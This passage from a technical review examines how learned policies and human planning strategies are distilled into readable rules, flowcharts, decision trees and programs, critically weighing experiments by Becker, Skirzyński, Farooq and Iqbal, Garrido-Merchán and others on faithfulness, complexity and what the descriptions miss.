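Becker and colleagues compared the two formats with 42 people, giving half a flowchart and half written steps. They used the rule for the constant variance tree, the most demanding of the three. To keep people from using their own strategies, they didn't mention that the numbers were rewards. They also replaced every predicate with a colour and marked each node with the colours that applied to it. People with the written steps got two sentences of instructions, which were to click nodes marked green and orange until a 10 appeared,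 and then nodes marked blue and pink.

| Measure | Flowchart | Ordered steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean click agreement | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| Median click agreement | 59.8% | 92.0% |
| Mean time per round | 31.6 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
| Mean expected score | 5.5 | 6.6 |

The differences in agreement (p = 0.018) and time (p = 0.002) were significant, but the difference in score was not (p = 0.09). Everyone started with a $2 bonus and lost 20 cents for each round with a wrong click or an early exit, so the payment scheme can't explain the differences. Because the colours meant participants didn't have to evaluate the predicates themselves, the groups differed mainly in how their instructions were arranged.

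However, Becker and colleagues wrote these steps by hand, so the experiment tests the format, not the output of DNF2LTL. The two sentences also omit part of the original rule. Under the flowchart, a player who has opened the leaves above the 10 goes back to searching if the best route doesn't pass through the 10. The steps may have been easier partly because players had less to do.

### Generated advice for a road trip and a mortgage

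The second experiment by Becker and colleagues used generated text. They recruited 111 people and analysed 109, of whom 55 received advice and 54 did not. Everyone completed eight rounds of each of two tasks:

- *Road trip.* The player plans a route to a city with an airport and pays for a hotel at each stop. Looking up a price costs $10. Hotels in airport cities cost between $260 and $380, except for one at $20.
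- *Mortgage.* The player chooses among three mortgages after revealing up to three interest rates for free. Each mortgage has one rate for the first year, one for the next five years and one for the last 25. The one whose rates fall over time is always the cheapest.

Both pieces of advice came from the procedure for the increasing variance tree, with only the dictionary changed. The mortgage version begins, "Click the most long-term interest rates that you have not clicked yet." It tells people to repeat this until they have seen all the long-term rates or found the lowest possible one.

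| Measure (means) | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest mortgage chosen | 46.8% | 80.7% |
| Click agreement, mortgage | 50.4% | 82.9% |
| Road trip score (out of a $500 budget) | 237.4 | 276.3 |
| Click agreement, road trip | 27.9% | 49.8% |

All four differences were significant. Both groups earned bonuses for their scores, and the people with advice were free to ignore it, so these results are better evidence of practical value than those of the flowchart experiments. On the road trip, the advice was worth about $39 a round, although people followed it only half the time. Of the rounds in which people departed from the strategy, in either task, they clicked nothing in about a fifth and began with the most immediate outcome in about a third.

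The experiment had no flowchart group, so it doesn't show that ordered steps beat a flowchart on realistic tasks. In the mortgage task, nobody came across the lowest possible rate, so the part of the stopping rule about that rate went untested. The experiment also doesn't show whether people understood the advice or simply obeyed it. Becker and colleagues suggest asking people why they followed it and testing whether they can explain why it works.

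The advice also came from a policy for a different task. Becker and colleagues chose the two tasks because distant outcomes matter most in them, as they do in the tree, and they supplied the analogy themselves through the dictionary. The results show that the rule is useful advice in both settings, but only the checks on the original tree can show how closely the text describes the policy it came from.

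### Language models as translators

A language model can translate a rule without a dictionary. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, tried this in job shop scheduling, where a factory has to decide the order in which jobs use its machines. Their system, ProRL, searches directly for a good program without imitating a source policy, but the resulting program needs the same kind of explanation. It chooses among standard scheduling rules according to weighted sums. One program uses "most work remaining" if

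$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$$

*AM* and *AO* are the shares of machines and operations that are available. *LD*, *JD* and *ST* measure how unequal the machine loads, remaining job times and operation times are. If this condition fails, a second weighted sum determines whether to use "least operations remaining" or "shortest processing time".

Hu and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.1 a description of the task, the grammar of the language, a definition of every term and the program itself. They asked it to explain the program's overall behaviour, the importance of each feature and the link between the conditions and the chosen rules. According to ChatGPT-4.1's summary, the program puts the jobs with the most remaining work first when many operations are available and "resources are balanced".

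Hu and colleagues propose a faithfulness check for such explanations. An explanation may mention only concepts that occur in the program, and every positive or negative influence it describes must match the sign of that concept's coefficient. They did not run this check, and they leave studies with human readers to future work.

Applying the check by hand raises a doubt about the paper's own example. *LD* has a positive coefficient and grows as the machine loads become less equal. If "resources" means the machines, the summary has this influence backwards. The phrase could instead refer to the job times or operation times, whose coefficients are negative, but then it is too vague to check. ChatGPT-4.1 is well behind the models of late 2026, which may make fewer such mistakes.

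A summary can also match the sign of every coefficient and still mislead. The coefficient of *AO* is positive, so the phrase "when many operations are available" passes the check. But if only a tenth of the operations are available, with *ST* at 0.2 and the other three measures at 0.5, the sum is about 0.31 and the program still chooses "most work remaining". The check doesn't cover constants, the relative sizes of the coefficients or the order of the conditions.

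A stricter test would give someone the explanation without the program and ask which rule applies in each of a sample of situations. A second language model could take the test more cheaply than a person. The share of answers that match the program's measures how much of its behaviour the explanation conveys, and the mismatches show which sentences need correcting. The sample should include situations where a sum is close to changing sign, since a vague explanation is most likely to fail there.

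## Judging a complete run: strategies recovered from human planning data

When the source is a group of people, the researcher has to decide how many strategies the group used and which extracted rules to keep, as well as check each rule against its policy. Skirzyński and colleagues faced both decisions when they ran Human-Interpret on the clicks of 180 people in the increasing variance tree. They could check their result against that of Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), who had already sorted clicks from the same experiment by hand in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*.

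Of the three groups of participants, one received no feedback, one received feedback on the first move, and one received feedback on every click, designed to teach the optimal strategy for this tree. How often a strategy occurs in these data therefore depends partly on the feedback participants received.

### Choosing the number of strategies

Human-Interpret tries every number of clusters from 1 to 20, which gives up to 20 candidate lists of strategies. To choose among them, it calculates how probable each list makes the people's clicks.

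People slip, so each description has an error rate $\varepsilon_i$. With $K$ strategies, the probability of a click sequence $C$ is

$$P(C) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \prod_{t} \Big( (1-\varepsilon_i)\, r_i(a_t \mid s_t) + \varepsilon_i\, e_i(a_t \mid s_t) \Big)$$

Here $r_i$ chooses evenly among the actions that description $i$ allows, and $e_i$ chooses evenly among those it forbids. Suppose someone clicks two leaves without finding a 48 and then clicks a first-level node. For the rule "click hidden leaves until a 48 appears", the calculation is:

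| Click | Allowed? | Error rate 0.1 | Error rate 1/3 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaf | yes | 0.150 | 0.111 | 0.077 |
| Another leaf | yes | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| A first-level node | no | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.091 |
| Whole sequence | | 0.00039 | 0.00071 | 0.00058 |

The rule explains this sequence worse than random choice does if the error rate is 0.1, but better if it is 1/3. LPP would have given the rule a score of 0. Because the error rate can be adjusted for each cluster, frequent violations don't necessarily rule out a description at this stage.

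The researchers compared the lists by the *Bayesian Information Criterion* (BIC), which deducts a penalty for every adjustable number in a model. In the version where higher is better, it is

$$\text{BIC} = 2 \ln L - k \ln n$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of all the data, $k$ is the number of adjustable numbers and $n$ is the number of data points. If $k$ counts the error rates and $n$ counts the 5,400 rounds, an extra strategy has to raise $\ln L$ by only about 4.3 to pay for itself. The equal weights of $1/K$ are a much stronger brake. Going from ten strategies to eleven multiplies the probability of every round by 10/11 if the new strategy explains nothing, and over 5,400 rounds this lowers $\ln L$ by about 515.

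Human-Interpret also rejects any list in which a cluster has no description, which favours numbers of clusters that suit the vocabulary. It scores every list on the same clicks that the policies were fitted to. Skirzyński and colleagues mention cross-validation as a possible improvement, which would score each list on clicks held back from the fitting.

### The five strategies that survived

Results varied between runs, so the researchers ran the whole procedure ten times and kept a strategy only if at least seven runs found it. Five strategies passed:

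| Strategy | Share, automatic | Share, manual | Agreement with fitted policy | People's actions the rule allows | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click leaves until a 48 appears | 16.7% | 36.6% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The same, sibling by sibling | 31% | 0.36% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Do not click | 22.6% | 13.2% | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Click at random | 4.3% | 1.2% | 0.53 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
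| Click all leaves, sibling by sibling | 6.3% | not listed | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The agreement column averages the agreement between rule and policy in both directions. The likelihood ratio measures how well the description fits people's actions. It divides the average probability of those actions under the description by the average probability of actions that follow the description perfectly, so a perfect score is 1.

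The generated descriptions are stiff but clear. The shortest is "Do not click." In the strategy at the top of the table, people click unobserved leaves "until all the leaves are observed or the previously observed node uncovers a 48".

Four of the five recovered strategies match ones on the manual list. The exception is the incomplete rule to click all the leaves sibling by sibling, with no condition for stopping early.

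The two analyses disagree most about how often people click sibling by sibling and stop when they find a 48. Human-Interpret assigns 31% of the behaviour to this strategy, while the manual analysis assigns it 0.36%. Skirzyński and colleagues think the manual figure is too low, because the clicks in this cluster fit the sibling rule better than the strategies the manual method had assigned to them. This is reasonable evidence that people often click siblings in succession. Someone who picked leaves at random would follow the first leaf with its sibling only one time in five.

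But people may instead be clicking the leaves in order around the screen, which also opens each pair of siblings together. The DSL has no predicate for position, so "sibling by sibling" would be the closest available description of this. The recorded clicks could separate the two explanations. After finishing a pair, a player who works around the screen should usually move to the neighbouring pair, while a player who cares only about siblings should choose either remaining pair about equally often.

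### Finding the step that failed

Comparing each rule with both the fitted policy and people's actions shows whether a poor description of the people comes from the policy or from the rule search. The rule "Do not click" agrees perfectly with its policy but has a likelihood ratio of only 0.26 for people's actions. The policy therefore misrepresents the people in its cluster, and a better rule search would not have helped.

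Only 46% of the actions in the "do not click" cluster obey its rule, and the other 54% are clicks. Since each round has one decision to stop, people in this cluster clicked about 1.2 times per round on average. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the cluster combined sequences too diverse for one softmax policy to capture.

The reduction to top-scoring actions may also have contributed. Suppose a softmax policy gives stopping a probability of 0.28 at the start of a round and each of the twelve clicks 0.06. It clicks in 72% of rounds, but stopping is its most probable action, so the reduced policy never clicks. Comparing people's clicks with the softmax policy before the reduction would show which step was at fault. A good fit would point to the reduction, and a poor fit to the clustering or the features.

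The rule about clicking all the leaves has a different problem, because it agrees only moderately with the policy it was extracted from (0.73) and even less with the people. The rule search lost part of the policy's behavior, probably the early stops, which would have been among the third of the sampled operations that AI-Interpret set aside.

Dropped operations also distort the frequencies. If the search ignores part of a cluster, the human clicks in that part still count towards the share of the strategy that describes the rest. Skirzyński and colleagues estimate that Human-Interpret may have disregarded up to about 30% of people's operations in this way. The shares in the table are therefore cluster sizes, and the proportion of people who followed each description may be smaller.

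"Click at random" fits people perfectly only because it allows any click. When the researchers excluded this strategy, the average likelihood ratio, weighted by cluster size, fell from 66% to 62%.

### What the scores count

The 21 runs that the researchers made for their evaluation found 21 different strategies, of which ten were on the manual list. The published scores follow from these counts:

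| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4 of the 5 strategies kept are on the manual list | 80% |
| Recall | 4 of the 10 manual strategies found by any run are kept | 40% |
| Accuracy | 4 rightly kept and 10 rightly discarded, out of 21 | 67% |

A preprint version by Skirzyński and colleagues gives recall as 80% in its discussion and swaps the precision and recall headings in its table of scores. The journal version corrects both errors. The preprint's appendix also marks 11 of the 21 strategies as matches instead of 10. With 11, recall would be 36% and accuracy 62%.

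An accuracy of 67% is modest, because discarding all 21 strategies would score 52% (11 out of 21). Counting "click at random" as a success also raises precision. Jain and colleagues used that label for sequences with no apparent pattern, so a match there doesn't show how anyone planned.

The recall figure leaves out most of the 79 strategies in the manual list because it excludes any strategy that no run found. Measured against the full list, recall is 4 out of 79, or 5%.

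That figure also understates the method's success because it gives a rarely used strategy the same weight as the most common one. Skirzyński and colleagues report that the four matches account for 51% of planning operations. This number is the sum of the four manual frequencies in the table, which Jain and colleagues define as shares of rounds, so it should read "51% of rounds". Nearly all of it comes from the two most common strategies, which are clicking leaves until a 48 appears and not clicking. The method found both of these but few of the many rarer strategies.

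The manual list is also a doubtful standard of truth. Jain and colleagues went through the click sequences one at a time and added a new strategy whenever no existing one could account for a sequence. They continued until the list covered everyone, so its 100% coverage is a result of how they built it. In the published comparison, the manual method also gets 100% accuracy because the comparison treats its list as correct. Two researchers, Jain and Lieder, worked on both studies.

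Comparing how well each list predicts the clicks avoids treating either one as the truth. The average likelihood per click was 0.31 for the five automatic strategies and 0.43 for the 79 manual ones, or about 3 and 4 times the likelihood under random choice. The automatic list therefore achieves 72% of the manual list's likelihood, though the manual list is about sixteen times as long. The manual method has an advantage in this comparison because it can pick the best of 79 candidates for each round after seeing the clicks.

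The published standard errors make the scores look more certain than they are. To choose the threshold of seven runs, the researchers formed the roughly 350,000 possible sets of ten from their 21 runs. They tuned the threshold on 70% of these sets and tested it on the rest. Two random sets of ten share almost five runs on average, and every run occurs in both the tuning and the test data. The standard error for precision, 0.0002, reflects the number of overlapping sets and doesn't measure how the result would vary with new participants.

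The exact threshold probably matters little, since a slightly higher or lower one would usually select the same five strategies. In the preprint's appendix, the five surviving strategies each have 18 to 21 clusters across the 21 runs, while most of the others have seven or fewer. In the published test, the method returned its typical result in 79.5% of cases, and when two results differed, they differed by 1.45 strategies on average. This is good repeatability, but it doesn't show that the rules are complete, because the incomplete rule about clicking all the leaves was also repeatable.

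New data would provide a stronger test. The researchers could have extracted strategies from 90 participants and scored them on the other 90. Their code also comes with data from three other planning experiments, and they could have tried the same vocabulary and threshold on that data without further tuning.

### Twenty days against 120

Human-Interpret took about 20 days, including the work on the DSL and a day to analyse the output, while the manual analysis took about 120 days. The computer ran unattended for five of the 20 days, so Human-Interpret required about 15 days of human labour.

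However, the manual analysis yielded 79 strategies at about 1.5 days each, while Human-Interpret yielded five at four days each. The automatic method is more attractive for a second data set from a similar task, because the researcher can reuse most of the DSL. Skirzyński and colleagues put the work without DSL creation at about six days. They expect that allowing up to 80 clusters, enough to approach the detail of the manual list, would take about four times as much computing.

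The comparison also leaves out the effort of finding mistakes when there is no manual list to consult. For that situation, Skirzyński and colleagues propose that the program flag every round whose clicks are hardly more probable under the assigned strategy than under random choice. A researcher would inspect the flagged rounds, add predicates for any pattern they contain, and run the program again, stopping when a change to the DSL no longer reduced the share of flagged rounds by much. The researchers have not tested this version. It would probably flag the "do not click" rounds in which people clicked, but a new predicate would not fix them if the fault lies in the fitted policy.

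### Searching for programs that fit behaviour directly

Recent work fits programs directly to recorded choices, without first fitting a policy. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch, in which a language model rewrites programs and an evolutionary algorithm selects the best, and scored each program by how well it predicted the choices. In data from three species learning which options bring rewards, the programs predicted behaviour better than the best existing cognitive models.

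A larger study followed in May 2026. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, introduced DataDIVER and applied it to five data sets from humans, rats, flies and monkeys. It works in two stages:

1. A language model edits Python programs, and the system favours those that best predict each subject's next choice. Each program can have numerical settings that vary between subjects.
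2. The system simplifies the programs, rejecting any whose fit falls below a fixed floor. It measures complexity by *Halstead effort*, which uses the number of variables and operations to estimate how hard a program is to understand.

The researchers ran the search on half of the subjects and tested the programs on the other half. The Human-Interpret benchmark lacks this kind of test. The best-fitting programs beat handcrafted models by 5.8 percentage points of likelihood on the human data and by 0.5 to 1.4 points on the four animal data sets. Overall, the programs predicted about as well as neural networks.

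These programs were far too complicated to read easily, with almost 13 times the Halstead effort of the handcrafted models on average. Simplifying them to the lowest floor removed about 90% of that effort and made them simpler than the handcrafted models. Of the 58 programs tested, 54 still predicted significantly better than the handcrafted models. Kasenberg and colleagues found the simplest programs easy to understand, but often could not fully understand those with the highest floor.

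One discovery concerns people who repeatedly choose among four keys, each worth between 1 and 100 points. In the programs, the latest reward from a key replaces that key's old value, while the values of the other keys drift towards the average of recent rewards. Suppose a player presses the same key twice and gets 60 points, then 80. The key's value is now 80, and the 60 affects only the average towards which the other keys' values drift. A higher first reward would raise that average and so make the player *more* likely to switch. The researchers looked for this pattern in the original data and found it.

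This example also shows why readable code needs testing. The researchers first thought the programs adjusted the chosen key's value gradually, as standard learning models do. Automatic tests that removed parts of the programs showed that simply replacing the value worked just as well. Language models write programs in the vocabulary of the literature, with names such as "learning rate", so readers may infer a familiar mechanism that the program doesn't need. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds evaluation steps that human modellers normally carry out, instead of relying on predictive fit alone.

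Direct search would remove the fault behind "do not click", because it uses people's own choices to select programs, without fitting a policy first. The finished programs can still generate new behaviour. Kasenberg and colleagues used them to simulate choices and checked that past rewards affected simulated and real choices in the same way.

However, these studies cover repeated choices for rewards, so their scores are not comparable with those for Mouselab clicks. DataDIVER also searches for one program structure that fits all the subjects in a data set, with different settings for each subject. Human-Interpret searches for several strategies and estimates how common each one is, which suits a task where some people open every leaf and others don't click at all. A researcher could combine the two by clustering the click sequences first and then searching for a program that fits the clicks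 in each cluster. The clustering could still group people with incompatible strategies, but a poor fit to held-out clicks would reveal this.

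## Recognising when a policy is too complex for a short description

A rule learner nearly always returns something, so a researcher needs other signs that a policy is too complex for a short description. The rule for the constant variance tree kept only 75% of the optimal return but still describes a strategy fairly well. For other policies, the rules lose much more of the return or number in the thousands. The policy's complexity may be the cause, but so may the vocabulary or the learner.

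### Accuracy that costs thousands of tests

The plainest sign is a description that gains accuracy only by becoming enormous. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied simulated drones that move on a 20×20 grid, send each other messages and try to capture three targets. They fitted a decision tree to each drone's neural policy using 100,000 recorded decisions, then measured agreement on 20,000 others. For a team of five drones, the results were:

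| Greatest depth of the tree | Internal nodes per drone | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | not given | 91.2% |
| 12 | not given | 95.4% |
| 15 | about 1,800 | 97.9% |
| 20 | about 4,200 | 98.3% |

Going from depth 15 to depth 20 adds about 2,400 tests and removes only a fifth of the remaining disagreements. Trees grow this fast because each new level can double the number of branches, and a tree has to repeat a test in every branch where it matters. A person can follow one decision through 15 tests but can't keep 1,800 tests in mind.

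A machine can still check such a tree. Farooq and Iqbal translated the depth-15 trees into the language of PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system is to reach a given situation. The trees met 16 of the 18 requirements they checked, including all five for safety. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. One of the two failed requirements was about dividing up roles. The other was to capture all three targets within 200 steps in at least 50% of runs, and the trees did so in 43.8%.

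These results describe a model built from the trees and from estimates of how neighbouring drones behave, so they don't prove anything about the networks. The worst-case bound is too loose to help, because 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps gives an upper limit of 4.2 on the collision probability, and a probability can't exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes. Drones controlled by the networks collided in 0.2% of runs, and the other two safety measures were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees' results. The drones captured all the targets in 48.2% of runs, 4.4 percentage points more than with the trees. The location of the disagreements helps to explain this. About 68% occurred where a drone had at least three neighbours in range, but only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone, where a mistake could cause a collision.

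One suggestion for human auditors is to extract small subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone decisions. This is a sensible compromise, but the auditor then depends on the machine check for everything outside the subtree.

A huge tree doesn't prove that the policy is complex, because the tree's inputs may be poorly suited to the task. In the drone task, trees that used raw observations agreed with the network only 78.2% of the time, less than trees of the same depth that used features designed for the task. In Garrido-Merchán's DoorKey experiments, trees that used cell coordinates had a median of 359 or 387 leaves, depending on the learner, while trees that used relations such as "facing the key" needed only 17 or 14 to imitate the same networks. The coordinate trees also scored only 0.61 and 0.51 on the grid size they came from, against about 0.97 for the relational trees,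 although the paper's introduction describes the two kinds of tree as matching there. A researcher should therefore try better predicates before concluding that a policy has no short description.

### Slanted boundaries in many dimensions

A simple policy can still require many rules when its inputs are numerical. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions using two measurements, each between 0 and 1. The possible states form a square, and dividing each measurement into ten bins splits the square into a grid of 100 cells. Rules that compare one measurement at a time with a cut-off can only divide the square along the grid's horizontal and vertical lines.

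If the policy switches actions along a diagonal from corner to corner, the diagonal cuts ten cells in half. The rules assign one action to each cell, so they get half of each cut cell wrong, which is 5% of the sheet. With 20 bins per side, the diagonal cuts 20 cells, each a quarter of the area, so the error falls to 2.5%.

Garrido-Merchán proves a general version of this. With $B$ bins per measurement, and under fairly mild conditions on the policy and the states it visits, the best threshold rules disagree with the policy in at most a fraction $C/B$ of states, where $C$ doesn't depend on $B$. He also proves that the error cannot fall faster than $1/B$ for a flat boundary that depends on at least two measurements.

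The number of cells on the boundary grows much faster. With three measurements, the boundary is a flat sheet passing through a stack of small cubes, and it cuts on the order of $B^2$ of the $B^3$ cubes. With $d$ measurements, it cuts on the order of $B^{d-1}$ of the $B^d$ cells. Each cell contains $1/B^d$ of the space, so the cut cells together contain a share of about

$$\frac{B^{d-1}}{B^d} = \frac{1}{B}$$

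The error therefore shrinks at the same rate in any number of dimensions, while the number of cells to describe explodes.

Garrido-Merchán's proof counts cells, and one rule can sometimes cover many cells. It is possible to count the rules exactly for a policy that takes an action whenever its $d$ measurements add up to at least $d/2$. Suppose a DNF formula accepts every cell whose centre lies on or above this boundary. Any AND-group that covered two of the cells centred on the boundary would also cover a cell below it, so each of these cells needs its own group. With $B = 10$ and all states equally likely, the numbers are:

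| Measurements, $d$ | Cells in the grid | $B^{d-1}$ | AND-groups needed | States with the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 670 | 3.9% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 55,252 | 3.7% |

Halving the error requires 20 bins, which multiplies $B^{d-1}$ by 2, 8 and 32 respectively.

This policy can still be described in one sentence, since it adds up the measurements and compares the total with $d/2$. A single predicate for the sum would replace all 55,252 groups. But a trained network's boundary may be curved, and a weighted sum of positions, angles and speeds is harder to interpret than an unweighted total.

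Learned rule lists don't have to grow this fast, because they can leave much of the boundary undescribed. On LunarLander, which has eight measurements, Garrido-Merchán's lists grew from about 20 clauses with 2 bins to about 300 with 12, far fewer than $12^7$, which is almost 36 million. Their agreement with the network levelled off near 78%. This may be partly due to the learner, which adds at most three tests to a clause, while isolating one cell in eight dimensions can take 16. The number of measurements alone doesn't determine agreement either. The lists for Acrobot, which has six, agreed with the network in more than 95% of states with 8 bins. If agreement stops rising while the number of rules keeps growing, more bins are unlikely to help.

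### What pruning and regions recover

If a tree is too large, a program can try to remove the parts that matter least. Ringer and Tokic start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and count how often runs pass through each node. Their program removes the least-visited nodes in batches, runs the smaller tree, and keeps the change if the return stays above a set minimum. When a batch fails, the program splits it in half and tries each half separately.

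For the version of LunarLander with continuous actions, some of the trees along the way performed as follows:

| Leaves | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 63.9% |

The 32-leaf tree is a thirty-second of the original size and did better than trees with four times as many leaves. But the trees with one leaf more and one leaf fewer did clearly worse, and the returns of all these trees varied widely between runs. Because the 32-leaf tree was picked as the best of many noisy measurements, its measured return is probably too high, and anyone who wants to use it should measure it again on new runs.

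Pruning works when a tree contains surplus branches. On CartPole, it reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without hurting performance. But pruning cannot restore behaviour that the original tree failed to capture. On two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the trees achieved only 56% and 46% of the network's return even before pruning.

An alternative is to divide the state space into regions and use a different simple formula in each. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) assigns each state to the region with the nearest central point, and a linear formula for that region gives the action. The algorithm starts with one region and fits its formula to recorded actions. It then uses the value estimates learned with the source policy to find states where the formula's action has a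 low value, places new central points among them, and fits the formulas again.

One result for MountainCar, in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, has just three regions. Where the car starts, the force is

$$-1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$$

where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity. At $x = -0.573$, a stationary car gets a force of -0.51, which pushes it left, up the nearer slope. A car passing the same point to the right at a velocity of 0.02 gets +0.29, which speeds it up. In the last region, the car simply pushes right at full force. A reader can see how the policy builds up speed.

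The descriptions for harder tasks are much longer. The last column below counts the coordinates of the centres and all the weights in the formulas:

| Task | Average regions | Return of the regions | Return of the network | Numbers to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 5.8 | 90.8 | 93.7 | about 30 |
| LunarLander | 55.9 | 154.8 | 161.8 | about 1,450 |
| BipedalWalker | 116.7 | 226.0 | 313.0 | about 14,500 |

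For the two-legged walker, the method loses more than a quarter of the return and still produces a description that nobody could absorb. To find out which formula applies, a reader has to compare distances to over a hundred points in 24 dimensions. More regions don't solve this. A version that placed its centres at random used about 364 regions and reached a return of only 195. Deproost and colleagues concede that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give any insight.

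Both studies judge success by return, which can hide a poor imitation. In another of Ringer and Tokic's tests, the tree scored 233 on LunarLander while its source network scored 149. The tree lands better, so it must behave differently from the network in ways that affect return.

### Behaviour too rare to enter the rules

A short description can also look successful because the rollouts given to the search didn't include the difficult behaviour. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of rollouts is missing from a sample of 128 with probability $0.99^{128} \approx 0.28$, and from a sample of 64 with probability 0.53. A 95% chance of recording it at least once requires 299 rollouts, or about 3,000 if it occurs in one rollout in a thousand.

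Recorded behaviour may still not appear in the rules. If the behaviour is one odd click in a run of four, it makes up 0.25% of the recorded pairs, while AI-Interpret, with the settings that Skirzyński and colleagues used, ignores any cluster with less than 2.5% of them. If the odd clicks form their own cluster, it will be ten times too small even after a million rollouts. A somewhat larger cluster would pass this first filter, but its small size gives it a low value, so it would be among the first clusters removed when the search fails. Human-Interpret adds a third filter by requiring that seven of ten runs find a strategy. Pruning by visits is also biased against rare behaviour, because it tries to remove rarely used branches first.

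Checking the return won't reveal what the rules omit. A bad habit that loses 40 points in 1% of runs lowers the average return by 0.4 points. Rules that omit the habit score slightly higher than the source policy, so they pass the check more easily than accurate rules would.

Omissions from a short description matter most when the purpose is to find unwanted behaviour. Developers tend to notice and correct frequent faults, so those that remain after testing are likely to be rare. For example, a delivery robot might cross a closed loading bay in one run out of a hundred. An auditor who reads the rule "take the shortest open corridor to the address" would conclude that it never does.

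The defence is that a summary is supposed to omit detail. Skirzyński and colleagues argue that the rules don't need to capture some very idiosyncratic or complicated demonstrations, such as a trading policy's rare reaction to an unusual market. This is a good argument when the rules are meant for teaching, because a learner gains little from an exception that may never come up.

The argument is weak for an audit, because AI-Interpret chooses which decisions to omit by how common and how easy to describe they are, regardless of the harm they could do. A discarded cluster might contain harmless tie-breaking clicks or the policy's only dangerous action. The researcher could publish the discarded decisions alongside the rules, starting with the most harmful. The researcher could also look for a known danger directly, by writing a test for the unwanted outcome and starting many runs in situations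 where it seems likely. This search doesn't require a short description of the whole policy.

### Different policies with the same record

Even rules that match every recorded action don't show what the policy would do in unrecorded states. For example, suppose a robot steps left or right along a corridor of five cells, and the run ends when it reaches the cell containing a charger. There are 20 states in which the robot and the charger are in different cells. If the charger is in cell 5 in every recorded run, the record covers only four of these states.

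| Robot | Charger | Policy A: step towards the charger | Policy B: always step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 1 to 4 | Cell 5 | right | right |
| Cell 3 | Cell 1 | left | right |
| Cell 4 | Cell 2 | left | right |

The rules "if the charger is to the right, step right" and "step right" both fit the record of the two policies perfectly. With two actions available in each of the 16 unvisited states, $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ deterministic policies match the record exactly. A search biased toward short formulas will pick one of them, but this bias comes from the designer's grammar and is not evidence about the network.

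A researcher can test a frozen policy in new states, for example by putting the charger in cell 1 and seeing where the robot goes. In a larger task, somebody has to think of the situation that matters. Farooq and Iqbal warn that their safety results assume that the drones start at random positions, and may not hold if the drones start close together or in an arrangement chosen to cause trouble. They suggest repeating the machine check with other starting positions, without fitting new trees. But they fitted and tested the trees on runs from the original positions, so they would first need to measure how well the trees agree with the networks in the new runs.

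Testing all 20 states of the corridor would show what the robot does in each one, but not how it computes its actions. Policy A might compare the two positions or look up the action in a table with 20 entries. Both versions produce the same rollouts in this corridor. They behave differently when the corridor gets a sixth cell, because the comparison still works but the table has no entries for the new states.

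The rules in Garrido-Merchán's DoorKey program can predict where the agent will go, but the network must choose its moves differently. The program's *nav* predicate searches for a path cell by cell, while the network has only two hidden layers, so it cannot repeat a search step as many times as a route requires. To find out how the network chooses, a researcher would have to examine the network itself, for example by altering the internal values that seem to represent the key's position and checking whether the agent changes direction.

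For some purposes, predicting a policy's behaviour is enough. Someone who learns a planning strategy from a flowchart doesn't need to know how the original program computed it. An engineer who installs the tree in place of the network needs to understand only the tree. The drone study shows that a tree can predict a network's collision rate well under familiar conditions. Predictions about unfamiliar conditions need more support, because a tree and a network that behave alike under familiar conditions may behave differently under new ones.

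### Memory, images and language

The methods described so far assume that the current state determines the action. A policy with memory breaks this assumption if its memory holds something that the recorded state leaves out. Suppose a light at the start of a maze shows whether to turn left or right at a later junction. The view at the junction is always the same, so if the two directions are equally common, a rule based only on the view can be right just half the time, however long it is. Adding a predicate for "the light showed left" would solve this. A record that pairs identical states with different actions can suggest this problem, although a policy that chooses at random produces the same pattern.

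Farooq and Iqbal's drone policies have memory, so they gave the trees two summaries of the recent past: the rewards from the last five steps and the variety of the last five moves. Features of this kind accounted for less than 5% of the tests in the trees. The trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of decisions, so longer memories can have mattered in only a few of the decisions tested. For policies that depend more heavily on memory, a better target is a *finite-state machine*, which has a small set of internal states and rules for moving between them. Garrido-Merchán cites 2019 work by Koul, Fern and Greydanus that extracted such machines from networks with memory.

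With *image input*, another program must turn the picture into objects and positions before the search for rules can begin, because a single pixel has no useful meaning. The benchmark by Kohler and colleagues avoided this step by supplying the Atari games as lists of objects. If the detector misses an object, a correct rule will give the wrong action. If the network reacts to a shadow or texture that the detector ignores, no rule can include it. A useful test is to compare the network's actions on two images that the detector describes identically. If the actions differ, the vocabulary has left something out.

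*Language output* creates too many possible actions for a rule policy to list the allowed ones and choose among them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are $10^{100}$ possible replies of 20 pieces. In the studies by Garrido-Merchán and by Hu and colleagues, language models propose or explain rules, but the policies behind those rules play small games or schedule factory jobs.

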